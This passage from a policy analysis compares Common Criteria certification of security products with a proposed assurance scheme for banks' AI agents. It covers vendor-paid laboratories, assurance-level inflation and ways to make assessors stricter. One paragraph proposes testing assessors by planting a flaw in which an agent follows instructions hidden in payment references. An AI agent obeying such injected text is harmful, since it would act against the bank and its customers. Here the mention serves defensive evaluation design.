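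Changes to the platform are likely to be a more frequent problem. Stripe's platform connects its agents to more than a thousand skills and tools, and its teams modify their agents continuously. The draft requires a platform to track which agents depend on which components, so that an update to one tool voids only the Profiles that rely on it. This would help with tools that few agents use. But a material change to the platform's foundations would void all 500 Profiles, which would give the person deciding whether the change was material a reason to say it wasn't.

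### Who can afford to take part?

Companies that sell more can bear a fixed cost more easily. A $250,000 evaluation adds $500 to each firewall's cost if the vendor sells 500, and $5 if it sells 50,000. Large vendors also tend to have documents and experienced staff from earlier evaluations, while a newcomer has to spend months preparing or hire a consultant.

Paying for an evaluation was not always enough to get one. DLT told vendors that they also needed a prospective buyer to act as sponsor. A notice on NIAP's website in January 2009 required letters of interest identifying customers in the Defense Department or the intelligence community. A start-up could therefore need a government customer to get the certificate it needed to win one. NIAP had too few reviewers and had to ration them, but this method favoured companies that already sold to the government.

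Established vendors saw little benefit in the system. In Route Fifty, Symantec's head of product certification said the company was "just going through the motions". Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, thought evaluations would be fine if they cost $10,000 and took a few weeks, but he thought a company spending millions should put the money into the product. Jackson reports that evaluations still rose from 129 in 2004 to 240 in 2006, by which time American agencies had to buy evaluated products for national security systems.

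No such rule exists for agents, so the cost of a Profile does not yet keep anyone out. That would change if supervisors or business partners began to insist on Level 3. A large bank could spread the cost of its platform over hundreds of agents, but a small bank that bought one agent from a vendor would have to pay for its own Profile, even if 200 other banks used the same product.

Hsu and colleagues hope that benchmarks will help banks that cannot afford to evaluate agents themselves, though they expect benchmarking to cost more than any of the three levels. They also plan to measure how much effort Level 1 Profiles take, and to consider stopping if that effort is too great.

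Small banks might gain more from a standard configuration. A vendor could fix the model, tools, instructions and permissions of its money-laundering agent and pay an assessor to test that version once. Each bank would then have to check only its own credentials and data connections, and whether its analysts review the recommendations properly. The draft does not currently allow shared results to replace each bank's own tests, so it would need a rule that does, and another that voids the Profile of any bank that changes the configuration.

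## Does letting the vendor choose the laboratory weaken the evaluation?

If a vendor paid one assessor to test an agent on behalf of 200 banks, every bank would depend on an assessor it had not chosen. Buyers of certified firewalls have been in this position since the late 1990s. Economic theory predicts that vendors will look for lenient laboratories, but the published evidence for this is a handful of cases.

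### The argument from incentives

*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) traces the Orange Book's use of government evaluators to the Ware Report, a 1970 study for the US Department of Defense. The Ware Report recommended that experts acting for the authority responsible for a computer system test the system for as long as that authority saw fit. The testers therefore worked for the people who would be harmed if the system leaked information.

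But government evaluations often took two or three years, according to Anderson and Fuloria's *Certification and Evaluation*, so certified products lagged well behind the rest of the market. Under the European criteria, commercial laboratories did the evaluations for all but the highest grades. Vendors paid these laboratories, and governments regulated them. The Common Criteria kept this model.

Anderson and Fuloria explain the danger with an example from the economist George Akerlof. Suppose 100 used cars are for sale. Half are reliable and worth $2,000, and half are "lemons" worth $1,000, but only the sellers know which are which. Buyers might offer the average, $1,500. Owners of reliable cars won't sell at that price, so the price falls towards $1,000 and almost every car left on the market is a lemon. Software buyers have the same problem because they cannot see how secure a product is.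 A certificate is meant to let a vendor prove that its product is secure.

Buyers cannot see how thorough an evaluation was. Suppose one laboratory spends three weeks looking for flaws and another spends three days, and both issue a pass. The buyer sees two identical certificates. The vendor knows that the second laboratory asks fewer questions and finishes sooner, so it has an incentive to go there next time. The strict laboratory cannot charge more for work that no buyer can see, so it must relax its standards or lose clients. Anderson and Fuloria describe the same problem in English school-leaving exams, where schools choose among competing exam companies and prefer the easiest papers.

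The problem is worse when the people who choose the product do not bear the losses from its failures. If those losses fall on the vendor's customers, the vendor needs a certificate more than a secure product.

### How long should a laboratory keep looking?

A laboratory cannot easily be lenient when the tests are exact, as they are for a firewall's encryption options. It has far more freedom when it searches for unknown vulnerabilities, because no rule can define how much searching is enough. A 1999 protection profile for cash machines required evaluators to determine that the machine resisted an attacker with "moderate attack potential". An evaluator could have reported that it did after two days of searching or after twenty.

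Some invented numbers show how weak the incentive to continue can be. Suppose a laboratory works for a fixed fee, another day of searching costs it $1,500, and that day has a 5% chance of finding a serious flaw. If the laboratory misses the flaw, suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody else later finds it and the laboratory gets the blame. The extra day pays for itself only if the blame would cost the laboratory more than

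$1,500 / (0.05 × 0.10) = $300,000.

This leaves out the client's annoyance when a test fails, which makes the extra day even less attractive.

Patel, the former evaluator, reaches a compatible view. Patel sorts the ways evaluations go wrong into nine classes and traces seven to decisions that the vendor's product team controls, such as claiming features the product lacks. The other two, vulnerability analysis and the drift of products away from their certified configuration, come from the evaluation model itself. If Patel is right, choosing a more lenient laboratory would not fix most troubled evaluations, but it could greatly affect how hard anyone looks for new flaws.

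### The PIN-entry devices

The best-known failure involves the PIN entry devices that British shops bought from a bank-approved list. The devices were supposed to protect cardholders, but cardholders had no say in choosing them, and banks often told those who disputed a transaction that they must have been negligent or complicit.

For *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) bought two of the most widely used PIN entry devices, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, online for under $20 each. British bank cards of the time exchanged data, including the PIN, with the device unencrypted. Both models protected the banks' own secret keys fairly well but left the line to the customer's card accessible. The researchers tapped it with a bent paperclip on one model and a needle on the other, and neither device detected the tap. The recorded data was enough to make a magnetic-stripe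 copy of the card, which a thief could use with the PIN in cash machines that did not check the chip. They repeated the attack in a London shop for the BBC, with the consent of the shop's owner and the journalist whose card they used.

Both devices had passed an evaluation by Visa, which required a device to meet one of four conditions. One was that planting a PIN-stealing bug would take more than ten hours or cost more than $25,000. The taps took minutes with some practice. The Ingenico had also passed an evaluation against a protection profile from APACS, the British banks' trade association. This profile required the device either to detect a tap with high probability or to respond automatically in a way that kept the PIN safe.

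In November 2007 Drimer and colleagues sent a draft of their paper to Visa, APACS, the two manufacturers and GCHQ, the intelligence agency that ran the British Common Criteria scheme. They asked to see the evaluation reports, and they asked whether the devices would lose their approval and the laboratories their licences. They received answers only in February 2008, as the BBC prepared to broadcast the film.

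- **Visa** did not acknowledge the message, although it downloaded the paper.
- **The manufacturers** were no more helpful. Ingenico did not answer the questions, and Verifone, which by then owned Dione, said they were a matter for APACS, Visa and GCHQ.
- **APACS** denied that the evaluations were defective. It said that tampering was harder than the paper suggested, that criminals had simpler methods, and that very few devices had been compromised. It kept the devices in service and refused to name the laboratories, citing non-disclosure agreements.
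- **GCHQ** replied that the Ingenico had been "evaluated" under the Common Criteria but never "certified", so no national scheme had overseen the work. GCHQ did not object to anyone using the first word. It would object only to a false claim of certification.

APACS itself had approved the device, based on what Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson call "a secret report from an undisclosed laboratory" in *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, their public summary of the affair. The laboratory was licensed by some country's scheme, but APACS would not say which, so no scheme could discipline the laboratory. An ordinary shopper had little chance of knowing that "evaluated" and "certified" meant different things. Drimer and colleagues knew of banking experts who had relied on a terminal's certification in court.

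This case is imperfect evidence against vendor-paid laboratories, though critics often cite it. Outsiders do not know who picked the laboratory. Drimer and colleagues blame evaluations "funded by vendors", among other causes, while Anderson and Fuloria describe APACS as the sponsor. The banks had their own reason to want a pass, since the cheaper cards without encryption saved them perhaps $1 per card across 70 million accounts. The profile was also at fault, because it required protection for the line to the card that Drimer and colleagues doubted any cheap, compact device could provide. That does not excuse the laboratory, which should have failed the devices if none could meet the requirement.

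The case is better evidence of what happens without a scheme than of what happens when the vendor chooses the laboratory. A licensed laboratory evaluated the device in secret, with nobody checking its work, and passed it even though an attacker could defeat it with a paperclip.

### Is there evidence of laboratory shopping?

Anderson and Fuloria describe two cases in which the choice of laboratory looks strategic. In the late 1990s, the British and German governments thought France had proposed insecure standards for digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers have been at the wheel. The French side wrote a protection profile that suited French industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. Britain could then either accept the result or attack the work of a laboratory it had licensed, and it accepted. In the other case, the promoters of a national medical database in Iceland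 chose a laboratory with little relevant expertise to evaluate their security target.

Neither case shows a vendor comparing laboratories and picking the most lenient. The French seem to have chosen an English laboratory because its nationality would embarrass their opponents, and the weakness they wanted approved was in the profile. Anderson had criticized the Icelandic project in print, so his account of that case comes from a participant.

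Murdoch and colleagues add that laboratories with high standards complain of losing business. These complaints are the closest thing to direct testimony, and they fit the theory. But the laboratories are unnamed, and one that loses clients because it is slow or expensive might well prefer to blame its high standards.

The only hard number comes from website certification. Anderson and Fuloria cite 2006 work on TRUSTe, a private seal for trustworthy websites. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be malicious as sites picked at random, apparently because buying the seal was cheaper for dishonest operators than cleaning up. A Common Criteria evaluation costs far more and involves real testing, so the effect should be smaller there.

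The threat of losing a licence is supposed to keep laboratories honest. Anderson and Fuloria knew of no laboratory that had lost one, however many flaws later came to light in products it had passed, and Murdoch and colleagues repeated the point in 2012. Those statements are at least fourteen years old and cover only what the researchers had heard of. Drimer and colleagues suggest that schemes are reluctant to withdraw a licence because doing so would undermine confidence in the whole system and might drive evaluation work abroad. Ross Anderson co-wrote all three papers, so they present one research group's case rather than three independent findings.

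Researchers should be able to get better evidence. Certification reports usually name the laboratory, so researchers could compare how often serious flaws later appeared in the products each laboratory evaluated, adjusting for product type and popularity. They could also measure how often vendors change laboratories after a difficult evaluation. The most convincing evidence would come from giving the same flawed product to several laboratories without telling them it was a test.

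### What holds laboratories back

Defenders of the Common Criteria can point to four safeguards. Laboratories need accreditation, which requires competent staff and proper procedures. The scheme reviews every evaluation before it issues a certificate, and GCHQ told Drimer and colleagues that this "direct involvement" counters any race to the bottom. Prescribed tests leave less to the evaluator's judgment. Finally, laboratories have reputations to protect.

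The first three work well against careless or missing tests. A laboratory that skips a prescribed test has no packet capture to show for it, and the scheme will send the report back. A rejected report delays the certificate, so vendors have a selfish reason to avoid sloppy laboratories. The laboratory has no control over some other checks. In the United States, a vendor needs a separate certificate for each encryption algorithm it claims if NIST runs a validation programme for that algorithm. Patel explains that the laboratory cannot get around a missing algorithm certificate.

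None of this does much to prevent a laboratory from searching superficially for new flaws. Accreditation shows that a laboratory can search well, not that it did so in a given evaluation. The scheme's reviewers mostly see paperwork, in which a careless search that found nothing can look much like a careful one. NIAP was also short of experienced reviewers for years, which probably made superficial searches harder to catch.

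Reputation works only if customers know about failures and can go elsewhere. In 2006 the oil company Shell removed chip-card terminals from its British petrol stations after a fraud that involved tampering, and the vendor sold its terminal business. Shell was a large buyer and knew whose terminals had failed. But most shops took whatever terminal their bank offered, and in the Ingenico case no outsider could learn the laboratory's name.

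Letting vendors choose the laboratory probably weakens evaluations, mainly in the open-ended search for vulnerabilities. The effect is likely to be small where tests are exact and a scheme reviews each one.

### Who would choose an agent's assessor?

**The Agent Reliability Profile.** Hsu and colleagues do not settle who chooses or pays the independent assessor for a Level 3 Profile. Without a rule, the bank will do both. Hsu and colleagues leave the rules for assessors to the fourth of the draft's five phases, which would also decide whether a registry checks a sample of submitted Profiles. The benchmark requires an "accredited" assessor, but the draft does not say who would accredit assessors.

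Whether the bank's choice of assessor matters depends on who relies on the result. If the bank's risk committee wants to know whether the anti-money-laundering agent works, it has good reason to hire the strictest assessor it can find. The team that built the agent has less reason to, so the committee should do the hiring. But when the bank shows the same Profile to a business partner or a regulator, it benefits from a pass whether or not the agent deserves one, just as the firewall vendor does.

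The temptation to hire a lenient assessor also depends on who bears the harm when the agent fails. A bank whose payment agent sends $50,000 to the wrong account may have to make good the loss. If the agent that reviews money-laundering cases wrongly recommends closing one, and the analyst agrees, most of the harm falls on the victims of the crime. The bank suffers only if a regulator notices and fines it, so the temptation is greater for the second agent.

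Public supervisors already examine banks, a safeguard that buyers of PIN-entry devices lacked. Under the draft, supervisors could examine any Profile and the test evidence behind it. They could also review the assessors' work, but the draft does not require them to. The American agencies have so far left agents out of their guidance on models.

No government scheme signs off private AIUC-1 assessments. If vendors choose and pay the outside auditors, those auditors have the same conflict of interest as Common Criteria laboratories. The company's insurance business might offset this conflict, because an insurer that covers an agent's failures loses money when an auditor is too lenient. This works only if the insurer carries a substantial share of the risk and bases its premiums on the audit. A company that sells both certificates and insurance also gains from certifying more customers.

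**The White House Accord.** On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of its models, and form an internal team to do the same. There is no penalty for missing the date. Each company hires its own auditor, as vendors do under the Common Criteria, but the steps announced so far include no public body to review the auditors' work.

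The timetable makes this worse. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The auditors will therefore be in place before anyone has agreed the standards, and a company can choose its auditor partly by how that auditor expects to interpret them. This could change if the agreement becomes law, which *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports the White House is considering. In any case, the auditors will monitor AI companies' models and will not assess a bank's agent, which has its own tools, credentials and analysts.

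AI assessors also face a pressure that firewall laboratories do not. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI companies give outside assessors access voluntarily, and that an assessor needs the company's goodwill to get access to the next model. Many of today's assessors are non-profits that live partly on donations and can afford to lose a fee, but a critical report could lose them the access they need to do their work.

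### Which remedies would work?

In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues say they fear that if the audited company pays, auditors competing for contracts will end up "rubber stamping". They list other sources of money: insurers, pools run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors, and a levy on the whole industry. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. But they found little evidence about how well any of these models works and do not recommend one.

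Pooled fees would need to be combined with a registry that assigns the assessors. If banks paid into a common fund but still picked their assessors, the assessors would still have a reason to please them. If a registry assigned the assessors but each bank negotiated the fee, the bank could use the fee to reward a quick and painless assessment. With both reforms, the registry would choose the assessor from a list, and the fund would pay the same amount whatever the verdict.

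A registry that assigns assessors will have difficulty finding suitable ones. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations employ only a few hundred people full time to evaluate the safety of the most advanced AI. Many of them concentrate on one risk, such as deception or biological weapons, so a random draw could easily send the wrong specialist to a bank. The registry should draw at random only among assessors who know the domain.

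Publishing reports is cheaper and could start at once. For agents, the most useful facts would be the assessor's name, who paid, how long the testers searched for new attacks, how experienced they were and how many attacks succeeded. A criminal could not learn how to attack the agent from these facts. A buyer could see whether the search took three days or three weeks, which the certificate leaves out. An assessor could still overstate the hours, so someone has to check them.

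Liability changes the incentives more directly. Anderson and Fuloria were fairly optimistic about industrial control systems because the companies that buy the equipment bear the losses when it fails. They thought those companies should drive the certification and have several certifiers to choose from. Shell had already agreed to push for one certifier's tests in its purchasing. Fuloria's research funding came from ABB, which makes such equipment. A bank that buys an agent and has to compensate customers for the agent's mistakes would be in a similar position. Liability has less effect on the money-laundering agent, because its victims will rarely be able to trace their losses to one closed case.

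Drimer and colleagues proposed rewarding outsiders who find flaws in certified equipment, at $10,000 per vulnerability for EAL3 and $100,000 for EAL4. The certification body would pay, so it would lose money when a laboratory was careless. In the earlier example, suppose the reward raised the chance of exposure from 10% to 50%. The extra day of searching would then be worthwhile if a missed flaw cost the laboratory more than $60,000. If the certification body recovered the $100,000 EAL4 reward from the laboratory, the laboratory's loss would exceed that amount. For agents, the reward should go to each new method of attack rather than each successful wording, because an attacker who finds one way to fool a model can often reword it many times.

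The most promising remedy is blind re-evaluation, in which a second assessor repeats some assessments without knowing the first result. Suppose a registry rechecks 10% of Level 3 Profiles and each recheck has a 50% chance of exposing careless work. An assessment team that does 26 careless assessments a year would have a 74% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.95²⁶). The rechecks would increase the number of assessments by about a tenth.

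The registry would have to interpret disagreements carefully, because agents do not behave the same way every time. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time has about a 22% chance of passing 300 independent runs in a row. Two honest assessors who each ran that test would reach opposite verdicts about a third of the time. One disagreement is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, and the registry should look for an assessor whose agents repeatedly do worse on rechecks.

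The registry could also plant flaws by asking a bank to submit a copy of its anti-money-laundering agent with a weakness the registry already knew about, such as following instructions hidden in payment references. An assessor who missed the weakness would have to explain how they had searched. Planted flaws test the assessor's open-ended search, which neither accreditation nor a review of the paperwork can do. They are also much easier to plant in agents than in firewalls, because a bank can copy an agent and alter its instructions in an afternoon.

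## Do assurance levels keep their meaning?

Common Criteria buyers could see a product's evaluation assurance level, but not how hard the laboratory had searched for flaws. The level grades how deeply evaluators examined the product, but many buyers took it as a grade for security. Competing products seem to have gathered around the same level, which then gave buyers little help in choosing between them. This is more likely than the critics' claim that vendors pushed the levels up until they meant little, because the evidence for a steady rise is thin.

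### How a grade for depth became a grade for security

The Orange Book probably encouraged the misreading, because its higher classes required more security features as well as deeper examination. The Common Criteria levels measure only the depth of examination, but officials kept using the old vocabulary. NSA's *Frequently Asked Questions (V4)*, from a 1999 copy of its evaluation website, called the levels "ratings" on "a uniformly increasing scale". NSA explained that the scale measured assurance, but a buyer used to the Orange Book could still assume that a higher rating meant more features.

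Two products at the same level may have no security function in common. Suppose two vendors sell e-mail gateways certified at EAL4. One claims that its gateway blocks malicious attachments and encrypts messages. The other claims only that administrators must log in and that the gateway records what they do. Laboratories examined both sets of claims to the same depth, so both vendors can advertise EAL4.

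Vendors had little reason to explain the difference. Forum Systems' *EAL Certification is Dead* accuses them of drawing narrow evaluation boundaries to finish sooner, then advertising the high level without mentioning the narrow scope. Forum Systems was promoting a rival kind of certificate, but *Common Criteria: Embrace, Reform, Extend* (2011), an industry discussion draft, also concedes that vendors' "very specific boundaries" had confused customers.

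Few buyers could work out the scope for themselves. Larsen, Burton and colleagues interviewed people across government and industry for the US Department of Defense in *Summary of the Review of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP)* (2006). Interviewees said 31 times that few people had the expertise to understand an evaluation's results. The review also found that many of the department's buyers treated the certificate as a "check box", whatever protection the product offered. Wesley Higaki, who ran product certification at Symantec, described the same habit from the vendor's side when he called the Common Criteria "just a procurement hurdle" in Washington Technology's *Could Common Criteria be better with vendor input?* (2007).

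### What the plus sign hides

A vendor that exceeds a level in some respect can call the result "augmented", usually written with a plus sign, as in EAL4+. Common Criteria (2022) allows the vendor to add a requirement from outside the level or replace one with a stricter version. The vendor must justify the addition and may not leave out any of the level's requirements.

The additions differ enormously in difficulty:

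| Addition to EAL4 | What it involves | Levels that already include it |
|---|---|---|
| ALC_FLR | Procedures for handling reported flaws | None |
| ALC_DVS.2 | Evidence that security at the development site is sufficient | EAL6 and EAL7 |
| AVA_VAN.5 | A search for weaknesses that a highly capable attacker could exploit | EAL6 and EAL7 |

ALC_FLR is a common addition to EAL4. A company with a good security-response team may have little to do beyond writing down its procedures, although a buyer may well value those procedures more than extra design documents. AVA_VAN.5 is much harder to meet, because the product has to withstand a far more capable attacker than EAL4 requires. Either addition produces EAL4+. EAL7 requires more than EAL4 in fifteen families of requirements, and meeting a higher requirement in any one of them can turn EAL4 into EAL4+.

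Even the full code can mislead, because the meaning of a component can change. The Common Criteria archive lists a 2005 German profile for biometric verification at EAL2 with ADV_SPM.1. At the time, ADV_SPM.1 meant an informal model of the product's security policy. It now means a formal model, which only EAL6 and above require.

Evaluators carry out the same vulnerability analysis at EAL3 as at EAL2, and the same at EAL7 as at EAL6, so a higher level does not always mean a harder search for weaknesses. Larsen and colleagues report that American defence profiles often added a stricter analysis on top of the level, which some interviewees called a "plus-up".

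### Did the levels inflate?

Corsec's *NIAP's Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles* describes an "arms race" in which vendors looked at their competitors' levels and chose higher ones, up to EAL4+, the highest that member countries generally recognised at the time. Purchasers came to expect those levels, and some concluded that a 4 must be better than a 2. Corsec sells help with evaluations, and its account contains no figures.

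Jackson advised the opposite in 2007, telling vendors not to seek a higher level than their competitors. The lowest level might be enough for a cheaper product. Going one level above rivals helps a vendor if buyers rank products by level, but the extra work is wasted if buyers only check for a certificate. In both cases, rival products are likely to end up at similar levels.

American policy pushed vendors towards EAL4. From 1 October 2007, NIAP accepted only products that complied with a US government profile or aimed for EAL4 or above, so a vendor whose product fitted no profile could no longer enter at EAL2. The United States also recognised foreign certificates only up to EAL4, a limit that later fell to EAL2 for most products. EAL4 was also the highest level at which vendors could usually afford to retrofit an existing product. Many vendors therefore had strong reasons to aim for exactly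 EAL4, and the plus sign let them claim a little more.

The published counts only partly confirm this. Janovsky and colleagues collected 5,356 certificates, of which 1,631 were active. Outside smart cards, they found 14 distinct grades, which is the number that seven levels, each with or without a plus, would produce. They also cite an earlier study in which "EAL4+" certificates made up around 40% of the total, compared with about 7% per grade if certificates were spread evenly over 14 grades. However, "EAL4+" could mean EAL4 and everything above it, in which case the certificates were less clustered than the 40% figure implies.

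Most of those certificates were also for chips and smart cards, whose high levels are poor evidence of an arms race among firewalls. A thief can measure the power a stolen card uses and time its calculations, so evaluators have to try such attacks too. Chip makers can design for a high level from the start, because a card performs a few fixed tasks. According to the 2011 industry draft, smart-card makers also have their manufacturing sites certified. When a smart card has a high level that includes AVA_VAN.5, the buyer knows that specialists tried hard to break it.

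Smart cards could also create a false trend in the average level. Suppose every smart card is at EAL5 and every other product is at EAL3. If smart cards grow from 20% to 50% of certificates, the average level rises from 3.4 to 4.0, although no vendor has sought a higher level than before. For a fair test, researchers could use the weekly data snapshots that Janovsky and colleagues publish to count certificates by level and year within each product type.

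For products other than smart cards, the evidence for clustering is mainly NIAP's rule and reports from people in the industry. The idea that evaluations at a given level became easier has less support. Corsec says vendors had to supply more evidence as the levels rose. It is more likely that the level became less useful for comparing products, because EAL4+ cannot help a buyer choose between five firewalls that all have it.

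### How the United States gave up the levels

Within a few years of setting EAL4 as a minimum, NIAP stopped using the levels. The vendor Forum Systems dates this to October 2009, while Black Box, which sells IT equipment, dates it to 2013. The official records show a gradual change that fits both dates.

Until then, the US government had graded its own profiles as basic, medium or high "robustness". Carothers (2009) reported in *New NIAP Strategy on the Horizon* that the scheme would eliminate the medium grade. The archive shows what happened next to two profiles for biometric devices.

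| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2007 | NIAP requires a US government profile or at least EAL4 | NIAP |
| 1 October 2008 | NIAP keeps the rule for another year | NIAP |
| June 2009 | News that medium-robustness profiles will go | Carothers |
| 1 October 2009 | Medium-robustness biometric profile enters the archive | Common Criteria |
| 9 July 2010 | Basic-robustness biometric profile enters the archive | Common Criteria |
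| January 2011 | NIAP paper relies on technical communities to write profiles | 2011 industry draft |
| 23 May 2012 | An American profile appears with "None" as its assurance level | Common Criteria |
| 2013 | NIAP stops accepting level-based evaluations | Black Box |

The change therefore began in October 2009, and NIAP had profiles without levels by May 2012. The end date of 2013 is plausible, but Black Box is the only source for it. The change was certainly complete by 2015, when an official glossary quoted in NIST's *Evaluation Assurance Level* stated that NIAP had switched to profiles.

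There were also problems with the most demanding evaluations. By February 2013, NSA had decided to withdraw its high-robustness profile for separation kernels, which are small programs that isolate other software on the same computer. NSA cited cost, complexity and the difficulty of maintaining assurance on complex commercial computers.

### What did the decision cost?

In return, buyers got products they could compare. NIAP (2023) also promises vendors more predictable, faster and cheaper evaluations. In the presentation *US NIAP Overview*, NIAP's director says the programme includes more than 250 products and 1,000 product configurations (Rolf, 2025).

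The best argument against the decision is that it removed a reward for deeper examination. Suppose a firewall vendor is willing to pay a laboratory to study its source code and attack the product for a month. Under the old system, the vendor could seek a higher assurance level or a plus sign, which marks requirements added to a level. Exact conformance rules out such additions, so the American certificate would not show the extra work, and vendors have no reason to do more than the profile requires.

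Corsec disputes that depth was lost. It concedes that the general assurance requirements in most of the new profiles resemble EAL1. But the profiles add specific instructions for each function, and Corsec thinks these require more testing and design evidence than EAL2+ and, in places, as much design information as EAL4+. This defence is good where the profile lists what to test, such as encryption, but weaker for unknown flaws, because network devices get only the lightest vulnerability search in the standard.

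Some other countries did not follow the United States. atsec reported that several schemes intended to continue medium- and high-assurance certification while helping to write the new international profiles, so that users could choose between the two.

For ordinary products, the United States probably lost little by dropping the old levels, because a product's level had depended on paperwork as well as attack testing. The loss is greater for products that protect the most sensitive networks. NIAP could have fixed the functional requirements in each profile and offered two or three depths of vulnerability search. Buyers could then have compared products on the same requirements and still rewarded vendors who chose a deeper search.

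The new system did not end the misreading. Keyfactor's *Common Criteria Evaluation* warns that listings for products under evaluation against the new international profiles often show "EAL 1 ASE_SPD.1". Readers can easily mistake this for a low grade, but it is what the profile requires.

### The headline level of an agent

Hsu and colleagues give each of the four parts of a bank's claim its own assurance level: autonomy tier (T), operational design domain (O), action classes (A) and control envelope (C). The lowest of the four becomes the headline level:

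L_headline = min(L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)

Suppose the money-laundering agent's levels are (3, 2, 3, 1). An independent assessor has checked that analysts really review its recommendations, and has tested which actions it can take. The bank has tested for itself whether the agent stops at the edge of its domain. Nobody has tested the controls, which the bank has only described. The headline level is

min(3, 2, 3, 1) = 1.

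Because the headline must be the minimum, the bank can't report the average of 2.25 or the 3 that a salesperson would prefer to quote. The rule also gives the bank a reason to improve the weakest part of its evidence. Testing the controls in-house would raise the headline from 1 to 2, whereas paying an assessor to test the domain would leave it at 1.

Using the lowest level as the headline loses detail. Four parts with three possible levels each give 81 combinations, of which 65 have a headline of 1, 15 have a headline of 2 and one has a headline of 3. An agent at (3, 3, 3, 1) gets the same headline as one that nobody has tested. The Profile shows all four levels, but banks will want the headline to reflect the higher ones, and somebody will probably start writing "Level 1+". MLCommons should forbid the plus sign before it appears and require anyone who quotes the headline to quote all four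 levels.

The minimum rule stops a bank from using strong evidence about one part of the claim to hide weak evidence about another, but the bank can still make the whole claim narrow or easy. It could limit the agent's domain to structuring and leave out rapid movements of funds. It could set low floors, or agree to 30 test runs instead of 300, which would show much less about the failure rate. An independent assessor could sign off on any of these claims, and the agent would still be at Level 3.

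Hsu and colleagues recognise that banks and vendors will want favourable classifications. They propose to classify agents by evidence, treat claims without evidence as unprofiled, and test in pilots whether this is enough. These measures should catch false claims but could still let through narrow claims that are true.

### How will people use "Level 3"?

Contracts will probably require Level 3 without specifying much about the claim behind it, because a purchasing department can check a number in seconds. If enough regulators and standards bodies also require Level 3, agents will cluster at that level, much as NIAP's rule encouraged products to cluster at EAL4. Banks under pressure to reach Level 3 will find that narrowing the claim is cheaper than improving the agent. This prediction will be wrong if early contracts routinely specify the domain, the floors and the number of test runs as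 well as the level.

Vendors will be tempted to advertise "a Level 3 agent" after one bank's deployment reaches that level. But another bank might give the same agent broader permissions, which the evidence from the first deployment would not cover.

The word "level" could also lead readers to confuse assurance levels with autonomy tiers. A higher assurance level means more independent evidence, while a higher autonomy tier means less human involvement. The draft adapts its autonomy tiers from the scale for automated driving, on which a Level 3 car drives itself and asks a person to take over when necessary. The equivalent for agents is T3. A reader who knows the driving scale could easily think that a "Level 3 agent" works without approval, although the money-laundering agent could reach assurance Level 3 while an analyst approves every case.

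The benchmark flag does not raise the assurance level, but some readers will also mistake it for a Level 4 because it costs more than any of the levels.

### A label that is harder to misread

Larsen and colleagues suggested grading products by suitable use, such as home, commercial or national security. Such grades would come closer to what buyers want to know. But somebody would have to decide which uses each product is suitable for, and a bank that issues its own Profile is badly placed to judge that for its own agent.

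Plain words would be safer. In the draft's comparison of the levels, Hsu and colleagues describe a Level 3 Profile as "Self-reported, independently tested". This is a better name than "Verified" or "Level 3", because it reminds readers that the bank wrote the claim. A label for the money-laundering agent might read:

An AI agent labelled "Self-reported, independently tested" recommends outcomes for retail money-laundering alerts. It covers only structuring and rapid movement of funds, and an analyst approves every case. An independent assessor tested its human approval, domain, actions and controls. The agent missed none of 300 alerts outside its domain. Two specialists attacked it for ten working days and succeeded twice. The bank repaired both weaknesses, and the assessor repeated the tests. The label is valid until 4 January 2027 or any material change.

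Marketing staff will try to shorten this label, so the scheme should require the "Use" line wherever the result is quoted. MLCommons could also test the label during its pilots by showing purchasing staff the labels for two agents and asking which agent can close a case without approval and which faced the harder tests. If many answer wrongly, MLCommons should change the label before contracts depend on it.

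## Why did mutual recognition narrow?

A firewall vendor that sells to ten governments would rather pay for one evaluation than ten. To make that possible, members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) agree to accept certificates from one another's schemes. The arrangement has more members than ever, but since 2014 they have promised to recognise most certificates only up to EAL2, down from EAL4.

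### What each country takes on trust

In 1998, Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the first arrangement to recognize one another's Common Criteria certificates. Thirteen countries took part in its successor, which began on 23 May 2000. Under CCRA's *Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates* (2000), agencies should be able to buy a certified product "without the need for further evaluation".

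Suppose an Australian ministry buys a firewall that a Spanish laboratory evaluated. The vendor paid the laboratory, a Spanish agency supervised it, and no Australian official has read the evaluation technical report. The ministry has to trust that the Spanish agency would have noticed poor work. Shared criteria do not remove the need for this trust. According to the 2000 text, no criteria can cover every eventuality, so evaluators and their supervisors must often use expert judgement.

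Members check one another. Before a country can issue certificates, foreign experts shadow some of its certifications and every existing member must consent. Members then reassess each scheme at least every five years, but these reassessments can cover only a small part of a busy scheme's work. Rolf reports 81 American evaluations in fiscal year 2024. At that rate, NIAP would complete about 405 in five years, and assessors who studied two in detail would see about 0.5% of them.

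Members' promise to recognise each other's certificates was never absolute. A member may refuse a certificate if recognising it would conflict with its own law, or if the product will protect classified information. If two countries cannot settle a dispute about a certificate, one of them may decline to recognise it. The arrangement has no legal force, so a vendor cannot enforce it in court.

### The cap at EAL2

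By 2011 the arrangement had 26 members, 15 of which issued certificates. The 2011 industry draft criticized inconsistent results between laboratories and suggested that vendors' freedom to draw their own evaluation boundaries had eroded recognition. Only a handful of members required their agencies to buy evaluated products, and vendors feared that governments would turn to national certification instead.

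The member governments met in Paris in September 2012 and agreed on a new direction. They would recognise evaluations against collaborative profiles, which governments, vendors and laboratories write together, and limit recognition of all other evaluations to EAL2. According to the CCRA's vision statement (2012), every member supported collaborative profiles, but two unnamed members opposed the limit.

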